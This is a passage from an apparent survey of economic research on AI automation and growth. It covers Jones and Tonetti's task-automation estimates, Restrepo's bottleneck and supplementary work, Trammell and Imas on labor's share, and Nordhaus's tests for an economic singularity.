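Korinek and Suh showed how much depends on the hardest human tasks but did not measure how fast machines are taking over such tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that pace for the United States since 1950 and use the result to simulate the coming decades. Their model is similar in structure to the one in the 2019 chapter, which Charles Jones also co-wrote. Production needs many tasks, and the scarce ones, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. They assume a task elasticity of 0.3, because most estimates of the capital–labor elasticity are below one and the task elasticity should be lower still.

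### Doing some tasks infinitely well

Suppose AI could do certain tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, while everything else in the economy stayed the same. Output would then grow by the factor

(1 / (1 − cost share))^(e/(1−e))

where the cost share is the part of all spending that goes to those tasks today, and e is the task elasticity.

The formula is easiest to follow when e is 0.5. As in the previous section, output is then inversely proportional to the average of 1/X over all tasks, where X is the amount of each task done. A task's cost share is its 1/X divided by the sum of 1/X over all tasks. Once machines do a task in unlimited amounts, its 1/X falls to zero. If this happens to tasks that made up a third of the sum, two thirds of it remains, and output rises by half.

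Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, and to all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP, or half of all labor income.

| Task elasticity | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
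| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

(Jones and Tonetti print the 19 percent figure as 18.) Both gains would be infinite at an elasticity of one, so the result depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured directly for tasks.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an everyday reason to expect small gains. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones's published essay puts cognitive labor at half of all inputs and still finds a gain of only 19 percent. That gain is consistent with an elasticity of 0.2.

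### When workers move to the remaining tasks

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that automating 90 percent of tasks could increase output 100-fold at a task elasticity of 0.5. The formula gives a 10-fold increase for the same case.

The difference comes from whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. In an example with 100 equally important tasks and one worker on each, machines take over 90 tasks and do unlimited amounts of them. If the 90 displaced workers do nothing, the other ten tasks continue unchanged, the average of 1/X falls to a tenth of its original value, and output rises 10-fold. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has ten workers, the average falls to a hundredth of its original value, and output rises 100-fold.

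Moving workers raises the exponent in the formula from e/(1−e) to 1/(1−e). At an elasticity of 0.3, automating 90 percent of tasks multiplies output by 2.7 if workers stay where they are and by 27 if they move.

The same change matters for cognitive work. Suppose cognitive work employs half of all workers, and they are as productive as anyone else at the tasks that remain. Machines already doing other tasks earn the remaining third of GDP. Investors may also respond, because capital earns more as it becomes scarcer relative to everything else. The table shows the gain in output at an elasticity of 0.3.

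| | Capital stock unchanged | Capital grows until its return is back to normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displaced workers do nothing | 19% | 35% |
| Displaced workers move | 48% | 169% |

The 19 percent is therefore the gain before anyone has adjusted to the new technology. After full adjustment, output is 2.7 times as large, even with an elasticity this low. Output then stops rising because the supply of workers for the remaining tasks is fixed.

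An economy would get more of this gain if people could change jobs easily, but a programmer can't become an electrician in a month. Some workers can stay in their occupation and spend more time on the tasks AI doesn't do. Jones gives the example of radiologists, who do more than read scans. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Drivers, by contrast, may lose out, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

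### What automation has contributed since 1950

To find out how fast machines have taken over human tasks, Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports on them. For each sector, they asked it to list at least 100 tasks that the sector has needed since 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked what share of each task machines performed in each decade. In the private business sector, the automated share came to 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

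Jones and Tonetti use this rate to explain the growth of total factor productivity, which is growth in output beyond what additional capital and labor account for. It averaged 1.2 percent a year. They divide it into two parts:

productivity growth = general improvement + capital share × machines' lead

General improvement covers people getting better at their tasks, along with anything that helps people and machines equally. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

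Official statistics imply that the effective number of workers per actual worker grew by 2.3 percent a year. Automation contributes to that growth by concentrating people on fewer tasks. By the rule from the previous section, it adds x/(1 − task elasticity), or 1.7/0.7 = 2.4 percent a year, which leaves −0.1 percent for general improvement. Nearly all productivity growth must then come from machines. With a capital share of 35 percent, that requires a lead of 3.6 percentage points a year.

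If firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labor, −0.1 is an upper limit and 3.6 is a lower limit. Jones and Tonetti think this is likely because tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines.

People have hardly improved since 1950, apart from better schooling, which the statistics count separately. Jones and Tonetti doubt that today's graduates, without a computer, are much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than graduates were then.

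In this account, automating a task adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens. A firm switches to a machine when the machine costs exactly as much as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine goes on improving. (In the previous section's table, output almost tripled at once because machines suddenly became able to do tasks at which they were already much cheaper.)

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would have happened if machines had improved as they did but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machine-made output would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero, but it actually rose to 42 percent. Growth therefore required using machines for more tasks as well as improving them.

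The weak point of the measurement is ChatGPT's count of automated tasks. If the true automation rate were half as high, the machines' lead would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and general improvement could explain almost all the growth. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti also called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times with better instructions, which would show how consistent the answers are. Checking whether the answers are right would require comparing them with historical records.

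### Three long-run outcomes

The historical estimates do not determine what happens to the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore consider three possibilities.

Machines may eventually do every task more cheaply than people. Output would then be proportional to capital, as in the AK model, where A is output per unit of capital. A keeps rising as machines improve, so growth accelerates.

Some tasks may always need people, and Jones and Tonetti use 5 percent of tasks as an example. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, unlimited output at the other 95 percent multiplies total output by 3.6, or by 72 if workers move to the remaining 5 percent.

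Both factors are relative to an economy in which people do every task, but machines already do most of them. If machines now do 81 percent of tasks and the capital share is 42 percent, the same equations put the final level at about 8.5 times today's output, with workers free to move. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would reach that level in 108 years. Once output is there, output per person can rise only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks. If that rate is 0.5 percent a year, as in the simulations, income doubles every 139 years and nearly all of it goes to workers.

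In the last case, people always do some tasks, but their share shrinks toward zero. Whether growth then explodes depends on how strongly higher output speeds up the invention of better machines.

### Abundance with little measured growth

Growth of 0.5 percent a year sounds like stagnation, but an economy could grow this slowly while most goods became almost free. Coey (2025) explains why with an economy that produces only houses and code. Programmers become ever more productive and builders do not. GDP growth is the growth of each sector weighted by its share of spending:

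GDP growth = code's share of spending × productivity growth in code

Suppose people at first split their spending equally between the two goods, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and productivity in code rises by 20 percent a year. That productivity will be 100 times as high after about 25 years and 10,000 times as high after about 50.

| Productivity in code | Code written | Houses built | Code's share of spending | GDP growth | GDP |
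| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 18 | 1.8 | 9% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 2.0 | 1% | 0.2% | 3.9 |

Code becomes so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it, even though they use 198 times as much. Its growth therefore adds little to GDP. Most programmers have become builders, so there are nearly twice as many houses. Once everybody is building, the number of houses cannot rise further, and GDP never passes four times its starting level.

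Measured output growth depends on which prices statisticians use. At first-year prices, output in the last row is 100 times its starting level. Modern GDP statistics regularly update the prices, which puts the increase at about 3.9 times. Coey compares the possible effects of AI with those of better lighting, which made people far better off without adding much to measured growth.

The low figure is more than a measurement error, because an index with updated prices tracks how well off people are if their tastes stay the same, as Coey grants in a footnote. The people in the last row have so much code that they would give up a lot of it for another house. To them, the change is worth about as much as a fourfold rise in income, far less than a hundredfold one. GDP can still understate the gain if statisticians miss new products or better quality, or if people's tastes change as they get richer.

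Coey also argues that the elasticity may rise, because anyone who finds a cheap substitute for the scarce good will earn a lot. A live performance by a string quartet is a standard example of work that cannot become more productive, but recordings have replaced most of the demand for it. Cheap code is unlikely to replace houses in that way, but it might replace part of what people now pay lawyers or teachers for.

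### A slow simulation and a fast one

To estimate dates, Jones and Tonetti need to explain how machines improve. In their simulations, the economy spends a fixed share of output on research. New ideas make machines more productive at every task and raise people's productivity by much less. Firms automate each task as soon as machines can do it more cheaply than people. More automation raises output, which pays for more research, which leads to more automation.

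In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines gaining 3.6 points a year on people. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at constant growth. The three long-run outcomes give nearly identical paths for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from decades of such growth whether some tasks will always need people.

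The other simulation assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the lead was 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the normal rate, so the 40 years to infinite income are more informative than the calendar dates.

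Jones and Tonetti summarize the feedback in one number, for the case in which the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero:

Φ = returns to research × (people's gain + capital share/(1 − capital share) × machines' gain)

Φ is the percentage by which output eventually rises when research spending rises by 1 percent. It depends partly on the returns to research, which are about a third, from the same study by Bloom and colleagues that Erdil and Besiroglu used. It also depends on how much 1 percent more ideas raises productivity at a task. That gain is 0.5 percent for people, and for machines it is 4.13 percent in the slow simulation and 9.96 percent in the fast one. With a long-run capital share of 36 percent, Φ is 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the fast one.

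As with r + d in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth explodes if Φ is above one. If Φ is below one, long-run growth depends on population growth:

growth of output per person = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

With a population growing by 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives growth of 19 percent a year. So in this case even the slow simulation leads to extremely fast growth, but only in the very long run.

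The slow simulation would become explosive too if capital's long-run share were 38 percent instead of 36, because Φ would then pass one. Capital's share was already 42 percent in 2023. The explosion would still take a very long time to build, because weak links slow every round of the feedback. The paper's evidence is therefore much stronger for slow growth over the next few decades, if automation continues at its old pace, than for a permanent limit.

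Jones and Tonetti's estimates have changed several times. In January 2026, they put the machines' lead at five points or more and found that without further automation after 1950, essentially all productivity growth would have disappeared. They put income in 2060 at 19 percent above its trend. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), the notes on a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half. The March version put the gain in income at 13 percent, and slides that Jones showed in May put it at 15 percent after 40 years. By July, they had lowered the task elasticity to 0.2 and growth in the fast simulation reached 13 percent in 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Growth in the slow simulation has stayed slow throughout, while estimates of automation's contribution to past growth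 have varied a lot.

### Objections to the slow path

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers the model a reasonable account of past growth but doubts that it will persuade people who expect more from AI, because little in it is specific to AI. In the model, for example, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks together, whereas in practice inventors would concentrate on the tasks that hold production back, since those pay best. Inventors had the same incentive after 1950, though, so the historical automation rate should already reflect it. The objection matters more if AI lets research respond to that incentive much faster.

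Coey also points out that the model does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot speed up its own development in particular. AI also does not change how productive research is in the model. The simulations use estimates from human researchers, which set the parameter for how much harder new ideas become to find at −2. If AI raised it to −1, the returns to research would rise from a third to a half, and Φ in the slow simulation would rise from 0.95 to 1.43. This is the more serious criticism because the slow simulation is already close to the point where growth explodes.

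Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that investors can accumulate. This is the central idea of the argument about AI and capital, but it would change less here than one might expect, because capital in the model can already replace people perfectly at any task it is productive enough to do. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they were good at the tasks that other machines still do poorly.

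Finally, each task in the model uses either people or machines, so a better machine never helps a person with a task that people still do. Coey thinks that people and AI often work on a task together. If AI let a programmer check code twice as fast, for example, the checking would still need a person but would hold production back less. In the model, this would count as people getting better at their tasks, and the historical estimates imply almost no such improvement since 1950. For such help to matter much, AI would have to help people with their remaining tasks much more than earlier machines did.

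Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones mainly about robots. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people will probably do for several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will outperform people at all such tasks that growth requires by about 2030, and that the economy will be growing at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The task elasticity would then matter little, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, so they can show little of recent AI's effects.

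The dispute is more about timing than economics, since the model also gives explosive growth once machines can do everything. Bayesian Investor's main evidence is that AI can complete increasingly long tasks on its own. That evidence comes from cognitive work, and the claim that physical work will follow at a similar pace is much less certain.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Jones has also worked on a model in which automation speeds up within a few years. In September 2026, he, Korinek and others published three scenarios through the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude. They use a task elasticity of 0.5 and do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. In the scenarios, AI affects only cognitive work, which employs 62 percent of Americans.

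| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of people's work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving where AI is used | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives a share of people's work done with AI of 4, 12 or 30 percent. That share starts at 1.4 percent in mid-2026. The modest result is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15 percent a year by 2030.

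The gain in productivity is roughly labor's share of income, 60 percent, times the share of work done with AI, times the cost saving in logarithms. In the substantial scenario, that is

0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 3.2 percent.

GDP rises by 8.3 percent because investors also add capital. Automation moves work from people to machines and raises the return on capital, so the capital stock ends up about 14 percent larger than it would have been without AI. More than half of the GDP gain comes from investment, even though most tasks still need people.

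The extreme scenario differs from Jones and Tonetti's simulations mainly in speed. In this scenario, AI fully automates nine tenths of the work it does and assists people with the rest, so machines take over 27 percent of people's work by 2030, almost all of it after mid-2026. That is about 9 percent of the remaining human work each year, five times the historical rate and slightly above the 7.5 percent at which the economy in the previous section became AK. But that result required automation to continue at the same pace indefinitely, and in the extreme scenario automation would run out of cognitive work.

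The scenarios also show how hard it could be to gain from moving workers to other tasks. In normal times, an hour of job search outside a worker's own group of occupations is 17 percent as effective as an hour within it. Korinek and colleagues assume this falls to 4 percent in the extreme scenario. In that scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. Cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations, where workers have become the scarce input, are 34 percent higher. Labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

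In every scenario, AI's effect on research adds less than 1 percent to labor productivity, partly because research still needs physical work and partly because new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The scenarios stop at 2030 mainly because they leave out rapid progress in robotics.

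They asked 10,980 American adults when AI will be able to do various cognitive tasks, how widely people will use it and how much it will raise productivity. With the median answers as inputs, the model gives results close to the substantial scenario.

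## Restrepo and Trammell: human work that growth does not depend on

In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, people keep tasks the economy cannot do without. People might also keep work because replacing them isn't worth the computing power. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out which kinds of remaining human work hold back growth and which don't.

The model makes two assumptions. Computing power, or compute, eventually becomes able to do every kind of valuable work at some finite cost, and the supply of compute grows without limit. For each task, the amount of work is

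X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people doing the task, Q is the compute used for it, and α is the compute needed to do one person's work. For physical work, Q also includes the energy that computer-controlled machines use. Restrepo thinks that compute can make up even for a missing human touch. Patients might accept an AI therapist that knew them perfectly, never got tired and matched a team of the world's best therapists, though running it might cost more than it was worth.

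### Bottleneck and supplementary work

In a competitive market, the price of a task equals what one more unit of it adds to output. Restrepo uses this price to define two kinds of work.

- A task is bottleneck work if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of the task, or its price, also grows without limit.
- A task is supplementary work if output can grow without limit while both its amount and its price stay below some ceiling.

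Restrepo's examples of likely bottlenecks include food, shelter, energy, science and national security. Supplementary work might include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and academic economics. People would miss this supplementary work, but a shortage of it would not be a crisis.

The first definition covers more than the ordinary meaning of "bottleneck". In the first section's economy with an elasticity of 2, output kept growing with a single worker, but the wage also rose without limit. That worker's task therefore counts as a bottleneck, although growth could continue without more of it. The same is true of any production function with a constant, finite elasticity. Work is supplementary only if its value stays below some limit, however rich the economy gets.

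### How output becomes proportional to compute

The argument runs as follows.

1. Output grows without limit. Even if the economy simply divided its compute equally among all tasks, output would grow at least in proportion to compute.
2. Suppose that only people do a certain bottleneck task. The number of workers limits the amount of it, so its price has to rise without limit.
3. Compute does not become more valuable as it becomes more plentiful. At some point, the price of the task therefore exceeds the value of the α units of compute that could do it, and firms start to automate it.
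4. Once compute does part of every task, a person who works on a task frees α units of compute for other uses. The economy can count its workers as if they were compute.
5. With constant returns to scale, doubling this combined total doubles output.

If all work is a bottleneck, output is then

Y = A × (Q + the sum of α × L over all tasks)

where Q is now the economy's total compute and A is the output that one unit of compute produces. Supplementary work that people keep adds a further amount, which has an upper limit because the number of people is fixed.

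Restrepo argues that AI eventually has to make even the goods in which people have a comparative advantage, although the theory seems to imply that AI and people should specialize in different goods. If AI made only bread and people made only wine, the supply of bread would keep growing but the supply of wine could not. Comparative advantage still determines what people do. People who can do several automated tasks choose the one that would take the most compute.

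Restrepo assumes that compute grows but doesn't explain who pays for it. If savers buy it at a constant price, the result is an AK economy, in which growth lasts only if compute is cheap enough.

### An economy with energy and pottery

To see what supplementary work does to growth, take an economy with one energy worker and one potter, each trained only for that job. Output is

Y = B + BS/(B + S)

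where B is energy work and S is pottery. Without energy, output is zero. Without pottery, it equals B. One more unit of pottery never adds more than 1 to output, so pottery is supplementary.

Suppose one unit of compute can replace the energy worker, while replacing the potter takes two. A unit of compute used for energy always adds at least 1 to output, so using two units for pottery instead would give up at least 2 units of output to gain at most 1. Firms therefore use all their compute for energy.

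| Compute | Output | Energy worker's wage | Potter's wage | Labor share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 8 | 9.9 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 98 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2% |

Now suppose pottery is as essential as energy, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, so that Y = 2BS/(B + S). The next table compares output in the two economies and in a third where pottery is essential but no machine can make it.

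| Compute | Pottery is supplementary | Pottery is essential, and machines can do it | Pottery is essential, and only people can do it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 9.9 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 98 | 100 | 34.7 | 1.98 |

The last column is the only one where returns to compute diminish until growth stops, as returns to capital do in the Solow model. In the first column, a person makes every pot, but output still grows in proportion to compute. That column would be the same even if machines could never make pottery. A task that only people do restores diminishing returns only if growth requires more and more of it.

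### What workers earn

A worker in an automated task earns A × α in the long run, the value of the compute that would replace them, so the energy worker's wage settles at 1. The potter's wage also approaches 1, but replacing the potter would cost 2. Wages in supplementary work always stay below the cost of replacement, because firms would otherwise automate it. Such jobs can last indefinitely, but their wages stop rising.

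Wages thus stay positive while the labor share falls towards zero. In the long run, the labor share cannot exceed workers' share of the total computing power of people and chips. At Erdil and Besiroglu's rate of 1.6 AI workers per chip, the world's AI chips in January 2026 matched about 24 million people, or less than 1 percent of a global workforce of around 3.5 billion. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the ceiling on the labor share would fall below 10 percent after about eight years. This assumes the brain does 10^15 operations a second. At 10^18, the top of Restrepo's range, it would take 15 years. The ceiling applies only once AI can do all bottleneck work.

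Restrepo also argues that workers as a group earn more than they did before AI. A representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If this isn't worth doing, their wages in the AI economy must be at least as high as their old output. In the example, total wages rise from 1.5 to 2, although the energy worker's wage falls by a fifth. When pottery is essential and machines can make it, total wages rise by only 3 percent.

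The argument requires that workers can produce without equipment or land, because they would otherwise have to outbid AI's owners for both. If workers do need them, wages can fall, as in Trammell and Korinek's example, where robots draw capital away from workers. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails when other finite resources matter, but expects the losses to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

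How wages change during the transition depends on whether compute or software limits automation. If AI systems can already do the work but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other jobs. If compute is plentiful but software is the limit, firms automate each task as soon as AI systems can do it, and wages can drop suddenly.

Restrepo also models compute doing research. With returns to research of 0.32, output grows 1.32 times as fast as compute. Growth stays steady because Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate. If output were invested in compute, growth would accelerate, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model.

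### Doubts about the route

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), commenting on the chapter in *Discussion*, suggest that its definition of general AI is stricter than necessary. AI would only have to do a set of tasks large enough to let output grow without limit, rather than all work. In the pottery example, AI that could supply energy would be enough.

This is a useful correction, but "without limit" is a weak condition. In a Cobb–Douglas economy, output also grows without limit when only capital increases, though with diminishing returns. If AI does only some tasks, output is proportional to compute when the remaining tasks are supplementary, as in the example Thompson and colleagues use.

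They also doubt that workers gain. Restrepo compares the AI economy with one that has no automation, but today's workers already use a great deal of it. Moving from partial to full automation could leave workers worse off, particularly if machines take over the most expert parts of their jobs.

Their largest concern is that compute may not keep growing. Compute has become plentiful partly because chips got cheaper, but the decline in chip prices has slowed. The price of microprocessors, adjusted for quality, fell by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. Specialized AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they are subject to the same physical limits.

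Better algorithms can make up for slower chips. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, or about threefold a year. More efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. But most of the improvement came from spending more on compute. If chips and algorithms both stopped improving, more compute would require proportionally more money, and many tasks that AI could do would stay too expensive to automate. The economy might then settle at a fixed amount of compute and never reach Restrepo's long run.

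Thompson and colleagues cite ARC-AGI-2, which tests the ability to apply unfamiliar rules, as evidence that some tasks need far more compute. In August 2025, the best AI score was 16 percent, compared with 62 percent for the average person, even though the cost per attempt had risen more than a thousandfold. AI has since largely solved many benchmarks that were hard in 2025, so this example is now much weaker evidence.

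They also cite a 2024 study which found that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Language models have been getting cheaper much faster than that. The delay between AI being able to do a task and replacing people at it may therefore be short for office work but long for visual tasks in small shops.

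### Wanting a person to do the work

Some work may need a human being whom compute cannot replace. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which matters to fans because people are competing. If enough of what people want is like this, human work could become essential again, even when machines can do everything.

In the slides *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo doubts that sport or art could be a bottleneck, because both compete with entertainment made by AI. People in different cultures also value different performances. Even if everyone came to value one form of art above all else, only a few performers would get rich.

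Trammell examines the question in more detail in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). A luxury here is something on which richer people spend a larger share of their budget. He shows that labor's share could rise to 100 percent even if people have only a mild preference for human services. His example measures well-being as

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods a person consumes and L the amount of human services. Machines can provide up to 10 units of well-being and people at most 1. With L fixed at 1, labor receives 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

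Labor's share rises through the Baumol effect, because each doubling of machine-made goods eventually cuts the value of one more such good by more than half. Human services are also a luxury in this example. When K averages 5, someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys none, while an extremely rich person spends about five sixths of their budget on them.

Trammell says growth models tend to leave out this possibility because they combine all goods into a single "output" and assume that rich and poor divide their budgets in the same way.

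### Why labor's share may fall anyway

Despite this example, Trammell expects labor's share to approach zero. The example has only one kind of machine-made good and nothing else that is scarce. In reality, natural resources, historical artifacts and patented products are scarce too, and the income that the example gives to labor could go to any of them instead. US mining accounts for 1.2 percent of GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 percent.

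Other machine-made goods may never lose their value as they multiply. Countries at war care about having more weapons than the enemy, however many both have. Some people would spend unlimited amounts on living longer or on philanthropy. Trammell adds, in a joint interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that people who never have enough would also save the most, so in the long run they would own most of the wealth. Their spending would then largely determine labor's share.

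Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone who goes to a concert for an hour gives up an hour of something else, and machines may make the alternatives much better. Trammell compares a human driver to a slow and bumpy horse that few people would ride today even if it were free. If people value an hour of machine-made entertainment more than an hour with a human performer, they will not pay anything for the performer.

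His main argument is that new products can draw spending away from human services. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their money on singers. A thousand years later, they spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors kept producing things that no number of horses could replace. Similarly, Coca-Cola Original had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today. Its maker could limit its supply, but competitors kept inventing other drinks. If AI does the inventing, new products could appear much faster.

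The best statistical evidence comes from Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023), which found that richer US households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labor to produce. By itself, this should have raised labor's share of income as the country got richer. Labor's share fell instead, because technology made production more capital-intensive. Trammell reads this as new uses for capital outweighing people's taste for labor-intensive goods. How much labor's share has fallen is disputed. In the interview, the economist Alex Imas mentions research in which it has not fallen when the accounting rules are held constant over time.

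### Imas and the relational sector

Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic about human work. Imas's *What will be scarce?* describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that are worth more because a person provides them, including the work of nurses, teachers, therapists and waiters as well as artists. In the interview with Patel, Imas calls performers the wrong example. A doctor might leave insurance forms and much else to AI, while patients still pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis and support them.

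One experiment supports the idea that people value human work for its own sake. Participants bid for art prints made by either a person or AI. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44 percent and of AI-made prints by 21 percent. Imas argues that human work keeps a connection to its maker, while people regard anything made by AI as easy to reproduce.

Household spending data support the same view. The richest fifth of US households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in total, and the gap is much larger for dining out, entertainment and education. Imas also cites research attributing over three quarters of past shifts between agriculture, manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and less than a quarter to changing prices. Imas concludes from this evidence that labor's share may well shrink but will not approach zero.

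Trammell replies in a comment on the essay that since the Dark Ages, the rich have spent more on human services than the poor have. Everyone has become far richer since then without moving most of their spending to human performers. The spending of today's billionaires may therefore be a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy when they are as rich.

The relational sector is certainly larger than the market for singers. According to Imas, sectors such as education, care and hospitality employ nearly 50 million Americans. But that number doesn't measure how much people would pay for a human once a machine could do the job equally well. Families hire nurses today mostly because no machine can do what nurses do. Imas says in the interview that the data needed to settle this do not exist. Researchers would have to ask people what they would pay for a service with and without a human in each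 part of it. The answers still wouldn't cover products that nobody has invented yet, which Trammell's forecast mostly depends on.

### Labor's share and the growth of machine output

Machines can keep multiplying even when the labor share is high. In Trammell's essay, as in his model with Korinek, machines can build more machines without human help. A taste for human services slows this growth only if people use fewer machines to build others, for example because they no longer much want more machine-made goods.

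The parameter η, from the section on Trammell and Korinek, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Labor's share of spending on consumption rises as long as η stays above one by some margin, but growth in machine-made goods fades only if η keeps rising without limit. Suppose machines earn 45 percent a year after wear, as they did in that section when A was 0.5, and people discount the future by 3 percent a year. If η is 2 for machine-made goods, each doubling of their quantity cuts the value of one more unit to a quarter. Labor's share then approaches 100 percent, yet consumption of machine-made goods grows by 21 percent a year.

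In Trammell's well-being formula, η does rise without limit, because it equals K. People would then increase their consumption of machine-made goods by a constant 0.42 units a year, which is 42 percent growth when K is 1 but only 4 percent when K is 10. Growth slows because people have little use for more of these goods, even though machines are as productive as ever. New products would delay the slowdown by giving people something else to want.

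Measured consumption can also level off while machine output keeps growing. In the same example, as in Coey's economy of code and houses, total consumption never exceeds about 4.2 times its level when K was 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it very unlikely that a preference for human-made goods would prevent explosive growth. Their calculation assumes the hardest case for their view, in which some human services are essential. If people insist on humans for a quarter of all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between goods is as low as one third, unlimited machine work on the other tasks still multiplies output by 8. With values they find more realistic, 5 to 10 percent of tasks and an elasticity of 0.7, output rises 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, or somewhat more.

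These are one-time gains, so output growth depends on how quickly they arrive. An eightfold increase takes about eight years at 30 percent growth, but if it takes 20 years, growth averages only 11 percent. The larger gains would allow explosive growth for decades. As with Jones and Tonetti's estimates, the gains are smaller if displaced workers cannot change jobs or if machines have already delivered some of the gains.

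Erdil and Besiroglu add that AI systems might one day own property and spend money themselves, with no preference for services provided by humans. They also point out that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even if consumers' tastes limited measured world output.

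## Nordhaus's tests and measured substitution between capital and labor

The models in the earlier sections show what would happen if capital could replace workers. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked in US statistics for signs that this had begun. He concluded that a singularity, by which he means growth above 20 percent a year, is not near, and the 2021 journal version kept that conclusion.

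Nordhaus starts with a simple simulation in which the number of workers is fixed and all capital is information capital, such as computers and software, which improves by 10 percent a year. The capital–labor elasticity is 1.25. Growth rises slowly for decades, then exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. By then the economy resembles the first section's AK economy with improving machines. Growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent.

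### Seven signs to look for

Nordhaus derived six signs from this model and a seventh from consumer spending.

| Sign of approaching takeoff | US data | Present? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Rose by about 0.2 points a year from 1990, and by nearly 0.5 from 2000 | Yes |
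| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, at an increasing pace | Fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | No |
| Capital grows faster than output | Capital per unit of output fell by 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year in the same periods | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990, 10.1% in 2012 | Yes |
| Wages grow faster | 2.3% a year in 1960–1990, 2.6% in 1990–2000, 1.5% in 2000–2013 | No |
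| Consumers spend more on goods that get cheaper | Slightly less, across up to 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929 | No |

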